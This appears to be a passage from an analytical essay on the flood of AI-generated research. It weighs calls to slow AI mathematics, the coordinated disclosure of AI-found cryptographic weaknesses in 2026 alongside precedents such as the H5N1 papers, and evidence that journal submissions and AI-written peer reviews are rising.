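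The later stages have practical value too. Terence Tao has remarked that engineers and physicists take their mathematics from textbooks rather than recent papers (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) argues that, even if valid, Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers, has had little of the impact one would hope for because other mathematicians have been unable to follow it.

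Cohn concludes that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, which seems too strong. In a reply to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts, Nguyen points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand. Correct results are also not yet plentiful everywhere. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes general agreement that recent AI results range from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that are "simply wrong".

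Mathematicians also disagree about the goal of their work. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, explains that some mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others mainly want understanding and solve problems to get it. He did not want to tell a large part of the profession, himself included, that its temperament was wrong. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, doubts that mathematicians agree on what their value to society is.

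### Whether producing less would lead to more understanding

Even someone who cares only about understanding might not want less production. Suppose the mathematicians in one subfield can understand five major results a year, and AI companies produce 30. If the companies cut production to five, the mathematicians would still understand five. The cut helps only if the other 25 results would have reduced the number that people can or will understand. Money for seminars, expository writing and students might raise the number they understand to eight without any cut.

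Thurston's career is some evidence that a flood of results can drive people away. His first subject was foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems and published the most important in papers that outsiders found hard to read. Within a couple of years mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field, and graduate students stopped entering it. Thurston was sure that plenty of interesting questions remained, and he thought people left because his papers were hard to learn from and little credit was left for anyone else.

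He handled his next subject, three-dimensional spaces, very differently. He sent notes on his ways of thinking to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and he was slow to publish proofs he already knew. Other people found their own proofs, some of which led to new mathematics, and the field thrived.

This may be the closest thing mathematics has to an experiment on pacing, but it is one man's recollection of two fields, and he changed two things at once, publishing proofs more slowly and explaining far more. If the explanations made most of the difference, companies could fund similar explanatory work without slowing production.

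Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn saw the same episode less favourably. They had used Thurston's main theorem on three-dimensional spaces as an example of a great insight whose incomplete proofs could become a roadblock for others. When Thurston defended himself, they replied in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* that he had steered the discussion away from whether readers can rely on the published record. Thurston thought the two worst outcomes would have been keeping his discoveries secret and producing an unassailable theory that was too hard to learn and had nobody to keep it alive. AI companies risk the second when they publish complete proofs with poor explanations.

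The best argument for delay is that when AI solves open problems, it leaves fewer for doctoral students to train on. Students learn to do research by working on open problems, and they show that they have learned by solving one. No amount of funding can make a solved problem open again. OpenAI's model failed on most of the problems it tried, so open problems remain, but a student who picks one of these is starting on a problem that a very strong model has already failed to solve.

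People can still learn by working on a solved problem. When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes, unaware that Euler had done it two centuries earlier. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes (the numbers 3n² + 3n + 1), looked for a pattern, and found that the differences between those differences go up in equal steps. He never got a proof, but he understood the topic much better when he met it at school.

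Unlike an 11-year-old, a doctoral student needs credit for a new theorem, but universities could change that. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes extending academic credit beyond new proofs to "motivated explanations", which show how someone might have thought of an idea. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher who also replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts, complains that the medallists blamed the companies and missed a chance to reform a system that counts papers. Reform would probably take years, and students already in training can't wait that long. This could justify a temporary slowdown, but not an indefinite one.

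### Understanding a theorem, a medicine and an aircraft

Scientists outside mathematics have similar worries. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. A scientist whose model predicts well may believe they understand the phenomenon when they only know what the model predicts. Researchers across a field may also drift towards questions that suit AI tools and forget that there are others.

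Messeri and Crockett argued for both effects but measured neither. Later evidence is mostly about the second. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while AI-assisted research covered a range of topics nearly 5 per cent narrower. But productive scientists may simply have adopted AI sooner, and a narrower range of topics does not prove shallower understanding. Brodeur's experiment, in which teams using ChatGPT found fewer major coding errors, is more relevant to the first effect, though it used an old model.

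In medicine, people can often use a treatment for a long time without understanding how it works. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. In 1971, the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it works by blocking the body's production of prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and inflammation. If regulators had insisted on knowing the mechanism first, patients would have waited 72 years for a useful drug. Doctors could see whether it relieved pain, and a controlled trial can measure such benefits and common harms even when no one knows what causes them.

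Vane's discovery was still valuable. It explained why aspirin can damage the stomach, since prostaglandins help protect the stomach lining, and it helped companies design painkillers meant to avoid that damage. One of these, rofecoxib (Vioxx), went on sale in 1999. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The designers understood the drug's mechanism far better than anyone had understood aspirin's in 1899, and it still did serious harm that only trials could establish. For a new medicine, good trials are therefore a better condition for approval than an explanation of how it works.

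The worst failures of a safety-critical design are too rare to measure. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 34 years for a fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying day and night. Engineers therefore have to reason about how each part can fail and what would happen next. If an AI system designed a flight controller that passed every test but that nobody could explain, there would be a strong case for keeping it off aircraft.

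That is a case for delaying the design's use, however, and the company could still publish it for other engineers to study. In mathematics, by contrast, understanding makes up much more of a result's value, but an unexplained theorem rarely hurts anyone, so the medallists' case that understanding matters is stronger than their case that slowing down is urgent.

### Whether a slowdown would achieve its aim

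If a company produced a proof and kept it private until someone understood it, only its staff and a few invited experts could study it, which was AGMAI's complaint about Yang–Mills. A limit on production avoids this unfairness, but it leaves everyone with nothing to study. Without the theorem on the zeta function, nobody could have written the follow-ups to it.

Tao suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a result should not be published if its authors cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He also suggests that a proof nobody can explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. Applied strictly, this rule would have held back many of the October papers, whereas AGMAI prefers to release such work promptly. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) gives a milder version, in which a machine check settles whether a statement is true, but the statement becomes mathematics only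 when mathematicians accept it. Companies could then post whatever they liked, but would gain prestige only after that acceptance. Mathematicians could adopt this rule without any company's consent, because they already decide which proofs to accept.

If AI could also write the explanations, there would be less reason to wait. Cohn finds current models much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, which he describes as often cryptic and needlessly complicated. This may not last, and Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) warns that anyone who hopes AI is inherently incapable of exposition will be disappointed. When the AI model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old question about when certain maps can be reversed, Tao published an explanation and disclosed that AI had generated the thoughts in it. Weinreich compares this to a novice who plays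 two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other, and who may win a game despite only relaying moves.

The comparison is unfair to readers who work through the explanation, but that work takes time whoever wrote the text. Cohn argues that nobody gains a deep understanding by passively absorbing even a good account. Thurston's readers called his notes inspiring and beautiful, but told him their seminars had spent three weeks on the details of one section. Tao adds that a text can be too polished. Human authors tend to write more carefully or apologetically where they struggled, so readers know where to slow down, and AI may remove those cues. Better AI explanations would therefore greatly speed up exposition but speed up acceptance much less.

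Public models may be the biggest obstacle to a slowdown, because people would keep using them to produce results even if every company stopped testing mathematics on its internal models. Tao describes the second round of First Proof, which tests AI on research problems whose solutions have never been online. Four AI systems built on models publicly available in May 2026 attempted ten problems, and expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of them. The cost was tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Weinreich reports that tens of follow-up papers appeared within a week of the Jacobian counterexample, many of them written with AI.

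AGMAI's request would delay only the results that need a stronger model than the public has, and only until a model of that strength was released. Those are often the results that upset mathematicians most, so even a delay of a few months might be worthwhile, if the companies agreed. But once the model was released, thousands of people could use it on the same problems that same day.

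## The case for delaying only dangerous findings

Most theorems are harmless, but a working method for forging digital signatures could hurt many people on the day it came out. Supporters of selective delay would release most findings freely and hold back only those that could do serious harm before anyone is ready. The length of the delay would depend on how fast people can respond, for example by repairing software or replacing an encryption system, so it would apply even to a finding already known to be correct.

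### How true information can do harm

Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied much of the vocabulary for this position. An information hazard is a risk that true information will cause harm, or help someone cause it, if it spreads. Bostrom describes several types, which differ in how much a person has to learn before the harm becomes possible. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which can set capable people to work even if nobody gives them a design. An attention hazard arises when someone points out available information that an enemy might have overlooked.

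A journal can reduce a data hazard by leaving out the details. This does little about an idea hazard, because the paper's title alone may show a rival that the result is possible.

Bostrom did not conclude that researchers should be secretive by default. He also described a norm hazard, the risk that convenient exceptions will weaken the habit of reporting the truth. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to keep the list of dangerous findings short and the rules for delay predictable.

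### How coordinated disclosure works

Software security has the most developed system of selective delay. Coordinated disclosure usually goes like this:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to whoever maintains the software, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The maintainer confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is and agrees on a publication date with the finder.
3. The maintainer writes and tests a repair, and warns other projects that use the same code.
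4. The maintainer releases the repair with a short notice, and users install it.
5. The finder publishes the details once users have had time to install the repair, or when the deadline passes, even if no repair exists.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If they fix it in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix.

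Without a deadline after which a flaw is published even if nobody has fixed it, many maintainers would have little reason to hurry, because a repair costs money and a secret flaw does them no harm until someone exploits it. Meanwhile, their users remain exposed to anyone else who finds it. If there is a 5 per cent chance each month that an attacker discovers the flaw independently, the chance that one has done so is 14 per cent after three months and 71 per cent after two years. Publication also lets users protect themselves when the maintainer won't, for instance by switching the software off.

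The extra 30 days are useful but imperfect, because an attacker can work out some details of the flaw by comparing the repaired program with the old one.

### Three cryptographic findings from 2026

AI companies delayed three sets of cryptographic findings in 2026, each for a different purpose. The first concerned HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, took about 60 hours to find an attack that halves the scheme's effective key size.

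Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies of its work to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published a full paper with code that demonstrates the attack. The designers, who included researchers in Leiden and Amsterdam, withdrew HAWK the next day. The delay gave them time to examine the attack and decide what to do. It protected no users, because nobody was relying on HAWK, which Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) calls experimental.

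The attack that ended a candidate standard was quick to confirm. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. Anthropic published another result the same day, a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. This attack did not put the full cipher at risk. Claude found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in it. The harmless result was therefore harder to check than the dangerous one, which is a good reason to set delays for danger separately from delays for verification.

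The second set of findings concerned lattices, the mathematical structures underlying the main new quantum-resistant standards. On 16 November, Anthropic gave its results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. Anthropic's papers and the panel's assessment came out on 30 November. The main result was an attack that would need a large quantum computer. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), it would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks on the current standards, which were already far out of reach.

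The panel's main contribution was to explain what the results meant for systems in use. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a machine-checked proof does not establish the security implications people attribute to it. A reader who saw only the papers might have decided that the new standards were broken and stopped moving to them. CIRG warned against stopping, because a quantum computer could break the older systems far more easily.

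The third case was much more serious. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, but they said that the weaknesses do not affect the new US standards and are not an immediate threat to the public.

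| | HAWK | Lattice results | Weaknesses announced in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who heard before the public | The designers, in June, and US government and industry partners | Several members of CIRG, on 16 November | The US government, on an undisclosed date |
| What came out | Full paper and demonstration code | Papers and an outside assessment | The existence of the weaknesses, and advice to change systems |
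| What the delay was for | The designers' response | An independent account of what the results meant | Replacement of vulnerable cryptography |
| Length of the delay | One to two months | 14 days | No end date announced |

The December case resembles coordinated disclosure up to the private report, but no single maintainer can then issue a repair, because thousands of organizations have to replace their own cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to new cryptography in the first half of 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has kept its end-of-2030 target for the highest-priority systems, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. If the companies wait for everyone to finish, they will have to keep the finding secret for years.

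New cryptography also can't protect messages that an adversary has already copied. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a notice in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Those messages are protected only if the method for breaking their encryption stays secret until their contents no longer matter.

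The transition to quantum-resistant cryptography is already under way, which helps a little. About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has quantum-resistant protection, according to the NCSC. Willison (2026) quotes an argument from July that this was about the best time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the world was already replacing its old algorithms. If the same discovery had come ten years earlier, defenders would have had no replacement algorithms to move to.

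### Whether maintainers can keep up

Coordinated disclosure works only if maintainers can confirm and repair flaws about as fast as people report them. Suppose a project can fix ten flaws a month and an AI company reports 100 on one day. When a 90-day deadline expires, the project has fixed 30, and the company must either publish 70 unrepaired flaws or extend the deadline. Anthropic acknowledged in July that language models now find so many bugs that people struggle to keep up with sorting, confirming and repairing them.

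When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, more than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. This shows how much work was about to reach maintainers. It is only weak evidence that they were failing, because many of the discoveries were recent.

Projects with professional security teams have coped better. Early in 2026 Claude found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* notes that Mozilla patched serious flaws Claude had found. Volunteers who maintain a small software library have no such team, though large companies may depend on their code just as heavily.

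False reports use up the same people's time. curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, stopped paying for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026. Its bounty programme had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019 and paid out more than 100,000 dollars. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, said that more than 15 per cent of reports had been genuine in earlier years, but fewer than 5 per cent in 2025, partly because so many were written by AI. If each report takes an hour and a half to assess, finding one real flaw went from taking under 10 hours to taking over 30. Stenberg hoped that people would send fewer worthless reports without the prospect of payment, and curl still accepted reports of real flaws.

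A company that finds software flaws in bulk can do a lot to help maintainers by confirming each flaw before reporting it, sending a tested repair with the report, and paying for their time. Under Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It also supports open-source security directly. Credits help maintainers write repairs faster, but someone who knows the software still has to decide whether a repair will break something else.

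If that isn't enough, the company can send ten reports a month, the most dangerous first, and withhold the rest. It would then be pacing its findings to human capacity, much as Naito recommends for submissions. So selective delay avoids a general limit only while dangerous findings are few enough for defenders to handle, and in software there may already be too many.

### When there is no patch

Biology provides the best-known precedent for delaying a finding that could cause irreparable harm. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed from person to person.

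The teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011, a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. In Bostrom's terms, the board was trying to contain a data hazard, because the idea was already public.

This compromise proved hard to carry out. Public health laboratories had a good reason to want the details, because they could use them to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. But no system existed for giving the details to everyone with a good reason and nobody else. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 preferred delaying the full papers to publishing censored ones. In March the board reviewed revised versions and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The papers appeared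 in full in May and June, about nine and ten months after submission.

Supporters and critics of selective delay can both cite this case. The delay gave officials time to examine the risk and researchers time to explain their work more clearly. But most of that time was spent deciding whether to publish, and no new vaccine or drug was ready at the end. A software maintainer can finish a repair in 90 days, whereas a country may need years to prepare for a new virus, and may never finish. Nobody knows whether publication has made a deliberate outbreak more likely, so the absence of one since 2012 doesn't show that the board was right to change its mind.

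### Whether anyone can pick out the dangerous findings

The board's vote shows how hard it is to judge danger in advance. Eighteen well-informed people read the same manuscript, and a third of them disagreed with the rest. The lattice results looked alarming too, and newspapers speculated about broken encryption until CIRG explained that the standards were safe. A finding can also look harmless but become dangerous when someone combines it with another.

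Errors of judgement matter less if the first delay is short. Suppose researchers produce 1,000 findings, ten of them dangerous, and a panel recognizes nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It would hold back about 59 findings, about 50 of them harmless. Delaying those 50 by two weeks would do little harm, and the other 940 or so harmless findings would be released immediately. Delaying the 50 by a year would be much harder to defend.

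If the panel misses a dangerous finding, selective delay gives no more protection than having no rule. A general limit would at least slow that finding's release, but it would also slow the release of 990 harmless ones, and the dangerous finding might still come out before anyone recognized the danger.

The company that found the flaw also has its own reasons for calling it dangerous, since a frightening discovery advertises the model that made it. Knodel thinks the incentives behind AI hype conflict with responsible communication about security. An outside panel can correct for this, as CIRG did in November, but in December the public had only the word of the companies and officials. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but he had learned of it through classified channels and would not identify the algorithms. Outsiders therefore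 can't confirm the danger that justifies the secrecy, which brings back some of the verification problem.

### What an announcement gives away

It is hard to warn people about a flaw without also helping attackers. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, needed only hours to infer which family of algorithms the December discovery probably affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he compared the algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for with those it accepted as temporary substitutes. He may be wrong, but an attacker can make the same comparison. Anyone who reads the announcement also learns that a weakness exists and that an AI model can find it, a risk that Bostrom calls an idea hazard.

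Partial information also spread alarm. Shostack's *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, told people "Do not ignore this" after receiving a briefing, then retreated to advising them to follow the NSA's guidelines. The government's messages seemed to conflict. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that one notice of 2 December described a "significant threat" to sensitive information, while another issued that day said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

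Investors also had to guess. Bitcoin relies on cryptographic signatures, and its price was at a two-year low when the NSA's warning came out, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince: ‘assume anything that uses RSA’ after NSA encryption guidance*. The price rose by about 3 per cent after the companies' statement on 5 December but lost the gain by mid-afternoon. It often moves this much for no clear reason, so the warning's effect is uncertain. But people briefed privately on the details could in principle have traded on them, which is another reason to brief few people and only for a short time.

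Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worries most that frightened organizations will rush to replace their encryption. Without the years of planning that preceded the year 2000, they would spend more and might take down important systems. They also can't tell which systems to protect first if nobody will name the weak algorithm.

Silence would also have caused problems. Zvi recounts in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) that rumours of AI companies withholding such discoveries had circulated before the official warning. In November, news that CIRG existed was enough to start speculation, though it had formed to provide calm advice. Thousands of organizations also won't bring forward an expensive project by several years unless someone tells them why.

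The December announcement was easier to justify because the remedy does not depend on the details. Organizations should move to the new standards regardless of which older algorithm is weak, and *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) advises ordinary users to keep their software up to date. An announcement without details helps much less when the defence depends on knowing the flaw. Telling hospitals that an unnamed medical device has an unnamed fault would alarm them without helping them find it.

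### Whether someone else will find it anyway

Secrecy gains little time if a rival is about to make the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses independently in recent months, though they haven't said whether the weaknesses are the same. In their statement, they concede that American laboratories are not the only ones, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

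The attackers best able to rediscover a method are also best able to use it. Whitehouse expected the December weaknesses to remain "the domain of national security" and did not think criminals could exploit them. If an attack takes a government's resources, withholding the method does little against governments with strong AI models, which could rediscover it, and criminals couldn't have used it anyway.

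Even so, publishing would probably make matters worse. Attacks tend to become easier to carry out as more people work on them, and CIRG expects improvements to the lattice attack soon. Publishing full details of an attack on systems still in use would encourage similar improvements before people had replaced those systems. A six-month delay could be well worthwhile even if a rival made the discovery in the seventh month. The chance of rediscovery is a stronger reason to set a deadline and tell defenders early than to publish immediately.

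Someone else may also have found the flaw long ago. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the December weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. He has no evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information could say. But if it did, organizations lost years they could have used to change their systems without rushing. A government that both breaks codes and advises on disclosure has a reason to prefer a long delay, so Soghoian wants people from outside the security agencies to help make these decisions.

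Defenders can shorten the delay they need by preparing before anyone finds a flaw. CIRG recommends designing systems so that operators can quickly replace one cryptographic scheme with another, and NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) urges organizations to keep pace with a field that is moving faster than they are used to. The delay an organization needs depends on how long it takes to change its encryption. If that takes four years rather than a week, everyone who knows about the flaw has to keep it secret for four years, and someone else may find it in that time.

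## How far review has fallen behind and what gets through

The more overloaded reviewers are, the stronger the case for a limit. Submissions are growing several times faster than they used to, and editors struggle to find reviewers. The evidence is weaker on how much longer authors wait, how much of the growth AI caused, and how many false findings get past reviewers as a result.

### How fast submissions are growing

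| | Earlier | Later | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier, whole year | 3.5 million (2024) | 4.2 million (2025) | about 20 per cent |
| Springer Nature, whole year | 2.3 million (2024) | 3.1 million (2025) | more than 30 per cent |
| arXiv, whole year | 248,823 (2024) | 284,486 (2025) | 14 per cent |
| arXiv, September only | 20,569 (2024) | 40,363 (2026) | 96 per cent |

The publishers and arXiv supplied these numbers themselves. Achim takes most of the annual figures from their reports, and Knowledgespeak's *Springer Nature reports growth in open access and AI-powered publishing enhancements* gives Springer Nature's 2024 total. For comparison, scientific publications grew by about 4 to 6 per cent a year over much of the twentieth century.

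The publishers' totals overstate the number of new papers, because a manuscript that one journal rejects and another considers counts twice. They are still a fair measure of the journals' workload, since someone has to look at each submission.

Journals turned away most of the additional papers. Elsevier published just over 795,000 articles in 2025, according to RELX's *Corporate Responsibility*. That was 10 per cent more than the year before, while submissions grew twice as fast, according to MarketBeat's *Relx Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. Springer Nature received about 800,000 more submissions than the year before but published only 57,000 more articles. Some of the rest were still under review at the end of the year, but editors must have rejected many.

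arXiv has grown faster in 2026. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted 26.8 per cent more papers in the first eight months than a year earlier. To test whether mathematics had grown unusually fast, they compared it with a weighted average of other arXiv subjects that had closely matched it since 2018. Mathematics rose 11.9 per cent above this average in 2026, after staying within 2 per cent of it in each of the previous four years. The timing matches the arrival of models that can do research mathematics more closely than it matches the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. The comparison cancels out any effect AI had equally on all subjects, so it can't measure AI's total contribution.

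More mathematicians are also posting many papers in a short time. The share of authors with at least five papers in eight months rose from 2.45 to 3.80 per cent in a year, and the share with at least ten rose from 0.21 to 0.49 per cent.

### Fewer reviewers say yes

Achim cites Silverchair data from a major submission system, in which reviewers accepted 43 per cent of invitations in 2018 and 22 per cent in 2024. An editor therefore had to invite about nine people to find two reviewers in 2024, up from about five in 2018.

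Total reviewing probably held steady or rose slightly, because editors more than doubled their invitations over roughly the same period that the acceptance rate fell by about half, to 22 per cent. The acceptance rate also began falling long before language models. At six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56 per cent in 2003 to 37 per cent in 2015.

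It is harder to say how much longer authors now wait, because there is little public data for comparing many journals before and after 2024. Long waits are not new. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2013 study that found average times from submission to publication of nine to eighteen months, depending on the field. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a 2026 article in *Management Science*, attributes slower turnaround and less accurate decisions to rising submissions.

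The usual statistic, average time to decision, can also mislead. Suppose an editor rejects 40 per cent of papers after one week and reviewers take 20 weeks over the rest. The average is 12.4 weeks. Submissions then surge, and the editor rejects 60 per cent after one week while reviewers take 25 weeks over the rest. The average falls to 10.6 weeks, even though papers sent to reviewers take longer. A journal would have to report the wait for reviewed papers separately to show its backlog.

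### How much of the growth AI caused

The best-known estimate of how language models affect researchers' output comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted on three repositories between January 2018 and June 2024, and judged from the wording of each abstract whether a language model had helped to write it. They then compared researchers' output before and after their first flagged paper with the output of similar researchers who had no flagged papers. Output rose by 36 per cent on arXiv, 53 per cent on the biology repository bioRxiv and 60 per cent on SSRN, which mainly covers the social sciences. Estimates for particular groups of researchers ranged from 24 to 89 per cent, and were highest for people with Asian names at Asian institutions, who probably save the most effort when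 a model writes their English.

These figures are probably too high. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that the method finds a rise even when AI has no effect. Suppose a detector flags 15 per cent of papers at random. A researcher who posts one paper in a month has a 15 per cent chance of at least one flag, and one who posts four has a 48 per cent chance, so first flags tend to fall in busy months. The months before a first flag contain no flagged papers by definition, so they tend to be quiet, and later output looks high by comparison.

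Renault and colleagues then repeated the analysis with a deliberately useless detector, which flagged abstracts containing an ordinary word such as "data" or "paper". Output appeared to rise by about 45 per cent with this detector and about 43 per cent with a real one.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that the problem is real but not that it explains the whole association. When they made random flags as common as real ones, output after a real flag was still about 13 to 20 per cent higher than after a random one. Among people who had used AI in 2023, output was 17 to 25 per cent higher in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, though some of that may be general growth. Their most cautious comparison gave an increase of about 7 per cent. They do not claim that AI caused any of these increases,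 since people with more to write may adopt it sooner.

A rise of 7 to 25 per cent among users is therefore more believable than one of 24 to 89 per cent, at least for models available before mid-2024. Even a 25 per cent rise cannot explain the doubling at arXiv, because total output would go up by only 12.5 per cent if half of all researchers used AI. Newer models that can do more than polish prose, along with new authors, are a likelier explanation, but nobody has yet measured their effect in the same way.

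### Whether the additional papers are worse

Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) also found, as mentioned earlier, that sophisticated prose is a good sign in human-written papers but a bad one in AI-assisted ones. They scored each abstract for long words and sentences, and counted a preprint as good if a journal or conference had published it by June 2024. Publication is a rough measure of quality, especially for preprints only a few months old, but referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal. Editors have therefore lost a quick way to sort papers and must read further into each one.

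Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), a task force of the management journal *Organization Science*, had better data on quality in *More Versus Better* because they could see editors' decisions. They ran the AI detector Pangram on the abstracts of 6,957 papers submitted between January 2021 and February 2026. The table shows what happened to papers submitted after ChatGPT's release. A higher Pangram score means more signs of AI writing.

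| AI score of abstract | Papers | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15 per cent | 2,754 | 44 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 15 to 30 per cent | 771 | 39 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 30 to 70 per cent | 717 | 57 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Above 70 per cent | 473 | 70 per cent | 3 per cent |

Light use of AI did not visibly hurt a paper's chances, but papers written mostly by AI did very badly. Editors probably did not know which papers these were, so they must have been reacting to something else about them, which may have been the authors. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, heavier use of AI no longer made a significant difference to the decision. Perhaps weaker researchers use AI more, and AI lets them submit more often.

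The task force attributes nearly all of the journal's 42 per cent rise in submissions to AI-assisted papers. That figure is a little uncertain, because the period labelled pre-ChatGPT runs from January 2022 to November 2023, a year past the launch. Unless the dates are a misprint, the rise since the launch could be larger. One management journal can't represent all of science, though the incentives it describes are common. AI writing rose more at business schools that had earlier increased their publishing in response to a ranking based on a list of journals.

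Editors at this journal took on much of the new burden. They rejected 329 of the 473 papers with the highest AI scores without review and sent the other 144 to reviewers.

### Careless papers and false ones

Reviewers use AI too. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) quotes an analysis in which the makers of Pangram, an AI-text detector, checked about 19,000 papers and 70,000 reviews from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference. Pangram classed 15,899 reviews for the 2026 meeting, or 21 per cent, as entirely AI-written. Gartenberg and colleagues cite an independent test in which Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 human-written texts. At that rate, fewer than 80 of these reviews would be false alarms. If each paper had four reviews and the AI-written ones were spread at random, 61 per cent of papers would have received at least one.

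This is evidence that some reviewers did not do their job, but not that the conference accepted false papers. An AI review may even catch an error that a hurried person would miss. Still, humans did less checking than the number of reviews suggests. At *Organization Science*, more than 30 per cent of reviews show some AI involvement, according to the Organization Science AI Task Force's *More Versus Better, Part III*. Gartenberg and colleagues found that heavily AI-written reviews there focused more on theory and less on data, which is worrying if the aim is to catch false results.

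Invented references are also a sign of carelessness. In January 2026 the detection company GPTZero reported about 100 of them in roughly 50 of the 4,841 papers it scanned from NeurIPS 2025, another leading AI conference. All of these papers had passed peer review. A made-up citation shows that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked it up, and arXiv now bans authors for a year over such evidence. But a paper with one bad reference in fifty may still report a sound experiment, and the NeurIPS organizers likewise said that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content.

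Papers based on health surveys come closer to showing that false findings get through. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey publishes data on thousands of people, including their diets, blood tests and illnesses. Anyone can pick one factor and one disease, test whether they are correlated, and write up the result from a template. *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak et al., 2025) found 341 such papers. About four a year appeared between 2014 and 2021, and 190 appeared in the first ten months of 2024.

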